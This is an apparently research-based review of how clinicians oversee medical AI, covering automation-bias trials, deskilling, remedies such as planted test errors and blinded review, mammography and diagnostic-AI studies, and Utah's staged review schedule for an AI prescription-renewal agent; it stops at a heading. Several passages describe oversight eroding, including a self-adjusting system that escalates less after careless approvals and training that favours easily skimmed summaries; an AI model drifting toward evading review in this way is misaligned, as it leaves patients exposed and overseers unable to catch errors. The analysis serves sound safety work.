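Clinicians can also miss what a system fails to flag. Sánchez describes a study that tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they read 60 examinations. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they saw the AI's output. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. If the result holds more widely, it could make retrospective review less reliable, because a clinician who checks a sample of renewals knows that the agent escalated none of them and may look less carefully at the cases where it missed a problem.

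Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive than a number. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The recommendations were unaltered for half of the doctors. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

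Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the flawed advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

The average probably understates how much one piece of bad advice harms performance. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing out on good advice. It also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that these doctors were still vulnerable after training, but not whether training had made them less so.

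In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Approving a draft

The radiologists and the Pakistani doctors produced their own answers with advice available. A clinician doing pre-issuance review receives finished work and only has to approve it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in a simulation with 20 primary-care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers then checked whether the physicians' edits had removed the errors before the replies were "sent" (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*).

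Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%, and that 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. All but one of the physicians sent at least one erroneous reply, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe, so reviewers' opinions of a system's safety may be a poor guide to how many of its errors they let through. In the earlier renewal example, a catch rate of 30% instead of 80% would raise the escalation threshold from 1.5% to about 4%.

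The physicians knew they were in a simulation, which might have made them less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, so the physicians had more chances than usual to notice that something was wrong.

Real clinicians don't approve everything an AI writes for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. But they could ignore a draft and write their own reply, an option that a clinician with a queue of renewals lacks. The low rate also doesn't show how carefully they read the drafts they did use.

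Evidence from ordinary care is sometimes more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of specialists who had PreA's help from those of specialists who didn't, and it did barely better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments.

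The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If the chatbot was usually right, a specialist who copied its diagnosis would have written much the same note as one who reached the diagnosis independently. Automation bias shows up when the system is wrong, and an average over all notes can hide a few such cases. The result does make it unlikely that specialists abandoned their usual practice altogether.

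### Can clinicians lose the skill they need for checking?

Clinicians may also get worse at a task if a machine does it for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The operator practises less as the machine takes over but still has to step in when it fails, which is often when the task is hardest.

The main medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such a system. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with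 those done without AI in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648). This is a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5), or one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17.

The study was observational and didn't assign centres to adopt AI at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised this objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The doctors may have been busier or more tired in the second period, when they also did 734 colonoscopies with AI and the total rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may also have differed. In the study's own analysis, summarised by HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients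 aged 60 or over as in younger ones, while exposure to AI multiplied the odds by 0.69. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but a change in some trait they didn't measure could still account for part of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no overall loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly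 different from the start once the researchers adjusted for the mix of patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same.

The two studies, both co-written by Yuichi Mori, may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking the screen, so a doctor used to AI might search less widely when it is off. If so, the doctor's search habits have changed and may change back with practice.

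But the Norwegian result does not rule out some lasting harm. The statistical range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss.

A clinic that keeps its agent running resembles the Polish centres more than the Norwegian ones. Suppose it cuts a clinician's reviews from 1,000 renewals a month to the riskiest 200. She no longer sees the 800 routine requests that kept her familiar with normal cases, and the remaining 200 are harder. If her skill depends on regular practice, the cut could lower her catch rate on the cases she still reviews. No study has measured this for prescription renewals.

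Sending a clinician more cases to sign wouldn't necessarily maintain her prescribing skill, because reading and approving an agent's recommendation is different from deciding what to prescribe. She probably also has to handle some requests from the beginning, without seeing the agent's answer. A doctor in training needs this even more, since she has no earlier skill to fall back on.

### Which remedies work?

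#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A clinician can record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. This keeps the recommendation from shaping her first judgment and gives the clinic a record of every time she changes her mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea in 2021 with 199 people who used AI advice on a nutrition task. People relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they liked these designs less. The participants weren't clinicians, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

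Clinicians who decide first can still defer to the AI afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their own. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents kept their rating but changed their confidence in it, the main reason was trust in the AI.

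The method also eliminates most of the agent's expected time savings, because the clinician has to work out every answer herself. It makes more sense for a random sample of renewals and for high-risk drugs than for the whole queue.

#### Planted test errors

A clinic can insert known errors into the agent's output and count how many the clinician catches. This measures her catch rate directly, which the agreement rate can't do. Evans and colleagues used planted cancer cases in much the same way. The clinic must ensure that no planted prescription renewal reaches a pharmacy.

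Planting errors might also improve clinicians' attention by making errors less rare. A clinician who reviews 30 renewals a day from an agent that is right 98% of the time meets about 0.6 errors a day. One planted error a day raises that to 1.6. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people in laboratory search tasks keep finding rare targets afterwards. Whether this works for clinicians reviewing an agent is unknown, because none of the medical trials described here tested it.

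The measurement depends on which errors are planted. If they are all tenfold overdoses, a clinician can catch every one and still miss renewals of drugs that a hospital has stopped. The estimate is also imprecise when few errors are planted. A clinician who catches 16 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

#### Time floors

Software could block approval until the renewal has been open for a set time, such as one minute. If reviews now take 20 seconds, this would add about 11 hours of clinician time per 1,000 renewals. It would prevent a clinician from approving fifty renewals in a minute, but the clinician could still do something else while waiting. Apart from the waiting design in the nutrition experiment, there is little evidence that enforced delay improves checking, and none of the medical trials discussed here tested it.

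Review time may be more useful as a warning sign. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when cases get more complex. They acknowledge that employers could use the data to judge staff performance, and that clinicians who know about the measure may learn to keep renewals open for longer without reading them.

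#### Blinded second review

Two clinicians who each catch 56% of errors would together catch about 81% if their misses were independent, meaning that the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other. Their misses are more likely to be independent if the second doesn't know what the first decided. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that Dutch breast screening detected a larger share of cancers when the second radiologist was blinded to the first one's reading. This is direct medical evidence for blinding, but the radiologists had no AI recommendation.

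When two clinicians review a prescription renewal, the second should see the patient's record and the request, but not the agent's recommendation or her colleague's approval. If both see the recommendation and the same incomplete summary, both may make the same mistake, even if the second doesn't know that the first approved the renewal. Having a second clinician doubles the number of reviews, so few clinics could do this for more than a sample of renewals or a small group of dangerous drugs.

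#### Showing uncertainty

Among remedies tested in trials with clinicians and a language model, showing clinicians how accurate each recommendation is likely to be has the best evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each numerical rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

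The physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups received the same flawed advice, so this trial tests the remedy more directly than the earlier one tested the problem. It can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

A bigger concern is that the traffic light might miss an agent's real mistakes. The researchers wrote the errors used in the trial, and other models may recognise those fairly easily. If the models make the same mistake as the agent, the renewal gets a green light and the clinician has one more reason not to check it. A clinic should therefore test the signal on errors its own agent has made. It should also be wary of replacing the signal with a written justification, because Sánchez notes that explanations generated after the fact can increase trust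 without helping clinicians tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem has a more basic cause than poor review screens. They argue that an agent plans, calls on other software and produces intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, so the role of the person in charge becomes approving requests. Approving is dull, and she starts to do it automatically. She also gets less practice at the underlying task, so she becomes less able to recognise a mistake even when she does pay attention.

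Developers may use a reviewer's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If a tired reviewer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour summaries that are even easier to approve without thinking. HetMedAgent's self-adjusting threshold creates a simple form of this loop, since every careless approval makes the system escalate less. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. They want developers to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's performance, and they recommend combining several remedies, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI.

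This position paper reports no trial of its own. Much of its evidence about agents comes from software developers, who may have to follow hundreds of steps across many files. Its point about volume applies less to a clinician reviewing a renewal, who has one decision to make and a handful of facts to check, than to one overseeing an agent that runs a whole clinical workflow. The feedback loop it describes is a prediction, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether skill loss lasts.

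Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections: that people will adapt, that better tools will be enough, and that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. A more serious objection is that oversight should be judged by how many errors remain rather than by how attentive the reviewers are. Suppose clinicians working alone make 40 errors in 1,000 renewals, while an agent makes 20. If an inattentive clinician reviews the agent's work and catches 30% of its errors, 14 remain. Patients are still much safer than before, and restoring the clinician's full attention might not be worth the effort.

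The reply holds only while the agent's error rate stays low and someone is measuring it. If an update raises the agent's errors from 20 to 60, the inattentive clinician lets 42 through, which is worse than having no agent, while a clinician who catches 80% lets 12 through. The inattentive clinician is also unlikely to notice the change. Her approvals can't be used to measure the agent's safety, so a clinic that accepts lax review needs another way to find errors, such as blinded checks or tracking patient outcomes.

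## What happened to patients where clinicians reviewed fewer cases?

Breast screening has the best data on what happens to patients when clinicians check less. If screening misses a cancer, the woman often develops symptoms within a few years and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. Researchers can therefore count many of the cancers that reviewers missed, whereas a clinic that renews prescriptions can rarely count its errors this way.

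### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, as in most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if an AI program sorted the scans first. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to the AI-supported procedure.

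*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to finish reading the scan before they turned the marks on. They were also told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39% of these women, so they were willing to overrule the program.

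| | One or two readers, with AI | Two readers, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were still confined to where they started. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

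Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to count the AI procedure as no worse if the range excluded an increase of 20%, which it narrowly did.

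The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the difference in interval cancers nonsignificant. The range includes an 18% increase, so it is compatible with no reduction. Science Media Centre España's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as a 12% reduction.

The rates also correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference of 11. The difference should have been much larger if all 76 extra cancers found at screening had been about to cause symptoms. Some would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and others perhaps never. Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, but the higher figure may partly reflect harmless cancers, which count the same as dangerous ones.

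MASAI also took a reader away from most scans while giving the remaining reader a risk score and marks on the image. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The trial therefore doesn't show what would have happened if the hospitals had only dropped the second reader. It also didn't measure how many hours radiologists spent reading. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will read the scan may take longer over it, in which case the saving in time would be smaller than 44%.

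### PRAIM: a larger study with weaker evidence

The German PRAIM study covered more than four times as many women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist using the viewer marked a scan as normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer displayed a prompt to look again.

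After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women with and without AI.

The study was observational, because radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tags in their worklist before they chose. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. As a result, the AI group contained more healthy women, which would hide some of the AI's benefit. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scan. But if something else about a scan made radiologists switch viewers, the adjustment may have missed it. MASAI didn't have this problem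 because it randomized which women got AI.

The 56.7% cut in workload often cited from PRAIM is hypothetical. It was calculated for a scenario in which no radiologist read the scans tagged as normal. In that scenario, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

So little would have been lost because radiologists found few cancers among the scans the AI had tagged as normal. In the AI group, they called back 1,905 women with normal-tagged scans, and 20 of them had cancer. The AI's warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent an average of 39 seconds on a normal-tagged scan and 67 seconds on any other. If both readers of each scan took that long, they spent roughly 170 hours per cancer found among the normal-tagged scans, compared with 2.4 hours among the others.

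But the figure of 20 cancers may be too low. Among scans that the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group may have looked less carefully at scans tagged as normal, as British readers seemed to do when an AI had missed a cancer. They may also have moved odd-looking scans to their usual viewer, which would put more of the cancers in the control group. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in total. The study's follow-up was too short to count the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

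### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial tested the step that PRAIM only calculated. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*, the AI strategy labelled 19,917 of 31,301 scans as normal without human review and sent the other 11,384 to two radiologists, who had AI support. This reduced readings by 64%, from 62,602 to 22,768. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

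AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the share of women called back also rose by nearly 15%. So the strategy saved radiologists' time but created some extra work for the clinics that do the follow-up tests. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran the trial, found that both detection and callbacks rose with ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

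The trial was paired, meaning that every scan also went through ordinary double reading. This protected the women from depending on the AI alone, but it also meant the trial couldn't show what happens to a woman whose cancer goes untreated because no human looked at her scan.

#### Normal chest X-rays

Software can also report normal chest X-rays by itself. Plesner and colleagues tested one such program in 2023 on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The developers had set it to report an X-ray alone only if it was very confident that nothing was wrong. It left 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had identified 72% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

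Because of this caution, the program would have saved radiologists little work. It recognised only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, and those 120 were about 8% of all the X-rays in the study. The error rate is also higher when counted only among the 130 X-rays that the program would have reported without a radiologist, because 10 of them (7.7%) were abnormal. Most patients in this sample had an abnormal X-ray, so a clinic with healthier patients could expect a lower error rate and a larger saving of work. The study used old X-rays, so the program's decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

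#### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first program allowed to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or repeating the test in 12 months.

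In the trial behind the authorisation, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, the program could grade the images of 819 patients. It detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and cleared about 90% of the rest. These rates imply that it cleared about 70% of the 819 without a specialist, and that about 4% of those it cleared had more than mild disease. Retinal disease usually worsens slowly, so the next year's test will often provide another chance to detect it in patients who were wrongly cleared.

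For roughly 4% of patients, the program couldn't grade the images even after staff had tried again. A clinic should send these patients to a specialist. This simple form of escalation doesn't rely on the program's confidence in its diagnosis, because the program first checks whether it has enough evidence to make one. A prescribing agent could similarly escalate whenever it can't open a patient's recent hospital records. It would then have escalated the case of the woman whose hospital had stopped her blood-pressure tablets, provided it had asked about hospital stays.

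Patients can also get more care with fewer specialist consultations. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes got either an immediate AI eye examination or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with only 22% of those referred to a specialist.

### g-AMIE: an AI that takes the history

None of these programs talks to patients, but Google's g-AMIE interviews them by text and leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a physician, who reviews the case later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how one part of the system asks the questions while another checks every reply for individual medical advice before the patient receives it, and rewrites the reply if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE drafts a clinical note and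 a message to the patient. The physician can read the transcript, edit both documents, and either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases played by actors. The same actors consulted two comparison groups, one of 20 early-career primary-care physicians and the other of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Both groups followed the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether a human or an AI had done the interview, and a separate panel of physicians rated the results.

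| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison put the human clinicians at a disadvantage, because they had no training in this way of working and physicians normally explain their thinking to patients as they go. Vedadi and colleagues, who all worked for Google's parent company, warn against treating the results as a measure of how well clinicians perform in real practice. An AI program scored the diagnoses in the table, although the physician raters also preferred g-AMIE's.

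Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but the time for full consultations came from an earlier study, so this is not a randomised comparison. Review took slightly longer for g-AMIE than for the human groups, probably because its notes were much wordier. The physicians found the review work demanding. The saving came from shortening each consultation, as with the brain-stimulator software described at the start, and a physician still had to approve every case.

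The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. They improved the human groups' diagnoses more often, in about 10 to 12 of 60 cases. The cost rule predicts this pattern, since a good draft has fewer errors for a reviewer to correct and more correct decisions to spoil.

g-AMIE still benefits from review. In one case it overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the reviewing physicians consistently corrected invented or misremembered details of this kind, and their edits improved the follow-up plans. The reviewers could not question the patient directly, as physicians in practice often would.

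*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) later tested a related system, AMIE, with 100 real patients in Boston, who chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and never had to stop one for safety. The patient's final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases. Blinded raters considered AMIE's treatment plans about as safe as the clinicians' plans but less practical and less cost-effective.

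This study added physician review, so it provides no evidence about the effects of less review. The supervising physician spoke to each patient after the chat and corrected any errors, and the patient then saw another clinician as planned. The study had no comparison group and excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental-health complaint. It also had few patients. Even if one chat in 50 needed stopping, there would be about a 13% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats.

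### Do these results apply to agents that prescribe?

In breast screening, clinicians' time was much more useful on some cases than on others. Clinicians in PRAIM found about 70 times as many cancers per hour when reading scans that the AI hadn't tagged as normal as when reading scans that it had. The value of review probably varies in a similar way across prescription renewals, but a clinic would have to show that its agent can tell the risky ones from the safe ones.

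MASAI is much weaker support for letting an agent act alone, because a radiologist still read every scan and the consultation rate stayed at 100%. Suppose that each reader independently catches 80% of errors, so two readers together catch 96%. Removing one reader lowers this to 80%, and removing both lowers it to zero. Most prescription renewals have only one reviewer, so reviewing fewer of them means that nobody looks at the rest.

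A mammogram also gives the AI and the radiologist the same evidence, whereas in a conversation the evidence depends on what the agent asks. If it never asks about a hospital stay, the reviewer can read the whole transcript and find nothing wrong. In Vedadi and colleagues' study, g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs that the case designers had listed. Both human groups asked about fewer, and a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them, but a reviewer can't tell from the transcript which omitted questions mattered.

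Errors in prescribing are also harder to count. A biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer, but if a patient's kidneys get worse after a renewal, the cause may be the drug or the disease. Measuring rare harms also requires very large trials. If a trial had 50,000 renewals in each group and wrong renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, each group would have about 50 seriously harmed patients. Even if the two counts were equal, the trial couldn't rule out that less review had increased serious harm by almost half. A study with only 60 cases in which the agent acted can't measure such harms.

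Results from one version of a program may not hold for the next. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, a study of past Norwegian scans, found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version is better, but with it the same cut-off sends a different set of women to a second reader. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share with the top score was about 45% in both versions, so most of those women would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule. The company behind PRAIM's software updated its AI models three times during the study. Language models change at least as quickly. g-AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the version of AMIE that Boston patients used a few months later ran on Gemini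 2.5.

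## How are consultation schedules written in practice?

Because software changes often, anyone who wants to reduce clinician review has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify each reduction. Utah has written such decisions into contracts. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division can agree not to enforce particular rules against a company during a trial, initially for up to 12 months. For a prescribing agent, these include the rules against practising without a licence. In return, the company accepts a schedule that starts with clinicians checking every case and relaxes in stages.

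### Doctronic's agreement

The first of these contracts for a clinical agent is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It allows Doctronic's agent to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days.

The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent compares this with Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the guidelines support a renewal, the agent approves it, and if they don't, a physician decides. Physicians check the approvals in three phases:

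- **Phase one:** for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- **Phase two:** for the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every renewal after the pharmacy has received it.
- **Phase three:** physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

The agent, the patient or the pharmacist can escalate a case in any phase. Pharmacists can also see that a renewal came from an AI.

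The Surescripts check triggers an escalation if the network shows a newer prescription, such as one with a different dose. The check wouldn't help the woman whose hospital stopped her blood-pressure tablets, because stopping a drug doesn't create a new prescription.

The agreement fixes how many patients physicians will review, but it sets no required level for any of its benchmarks, which include the share of requests the agent approves and how often physicians agree with it. The patient count also doesn't restart when the software changes, although Doctronic plans regular updates. A new version could therefore receive lighter review based on patients reviewed under an earlier one.

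Michelle Mello, a health-policy professor at Stanford, warned of a related problem, "scope creep", in a commentary that TechTarget quotes. Scope creep occurs when a vendor changes a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders have already told Fortune (2026) that they hope to expand into new prescriptions in low-risk situations, such as antibiotics.

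### Patients, prescriptions or groups of drugs?

News reports gave different versions of the schedule. Fortune reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and 10% of interactions after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* placed the 10% sample in phase two. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, gives 250 patients instead of 250 renewals, which matches the signed agreement.

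In phase two, physicians would check 100 of every 1,000 renewals under the version reported in the press, but all 1,000 under the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also describes phase two as review soon after issue, with random sampling only in phase three.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally set to leave phase one after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications leaves phase one separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves the move.

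This change could greatly increase pre-issuance review. The drug list in the agreement has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and drugs that prevent blood clots. If the office uses those nine classes as its groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before phase one ends for all of them. Rarely requested classes will also stay under full review for longer.

However, a group can move to phase two with little evidence about some of the drugs in it. Most of the first 250 cardiovascular renewals might be for two or three common drugs, such as lisinopril and atorvastatin. Furosemide, a diuretic in the same group, would then move to phase two even if physicians had seen only a handful of furosemide renewals.

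The unit of counting also matters. A patient who renews four drugs counts once toward a threshold set in patients and four times toward one set in prescriptions. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people.

### The first five months

The state published results from the pilot's first five months in May 2026. The agent escalated 28% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. A second physician reviewed the other 9%, for which the first had asked for more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agreement rate rises to 97% when renewals approved by either physician are counted as appropriate. The second physician must therefore have approved about two-thirds of the renewals they reviewed.

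This way of counting can only raise the agreement rate, because nobody reread the approved renewals. If another physician had reread them and objected to 9%, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the agent's recommendations. The same agent could have an agreement rate of 83%, 91% or 97%, depending on who rereads which cases.

The office told the medical board in its slides, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, that physicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This would be reassuring if true, but testing it requires two physicians to read the same cases independently, including those the first would approve and not just the disputed ones.

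The results have other weaknesses. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the agent had gathered, so they could not see anything it had failed to find out. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Without that number, readers cannot tell how precise the 91% is or how many drugs it covers.

That figure is still more relevant than one the state used earlier. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce had cited Doctronic data showing that its agent matched human doctors in more than 99% of cases, and that critics objected to the lack of peer review. The 99% figure appears to come from a study co-written by two of Doctronic's founders and described in the company's proposal. In 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, the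 agent's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Those visits did not test prescription renewals, and when physicians checked actual renewals, they asked for more information about one in eleven.

Some of those requests may have been overcautious. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported no higher than "minor-to-moderate" on a published scale of medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but physicians were still approving every renewal, so this can't show how safe the agent would be alone. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, although the office concluded that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely.

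### How many requests would clinicians still see?

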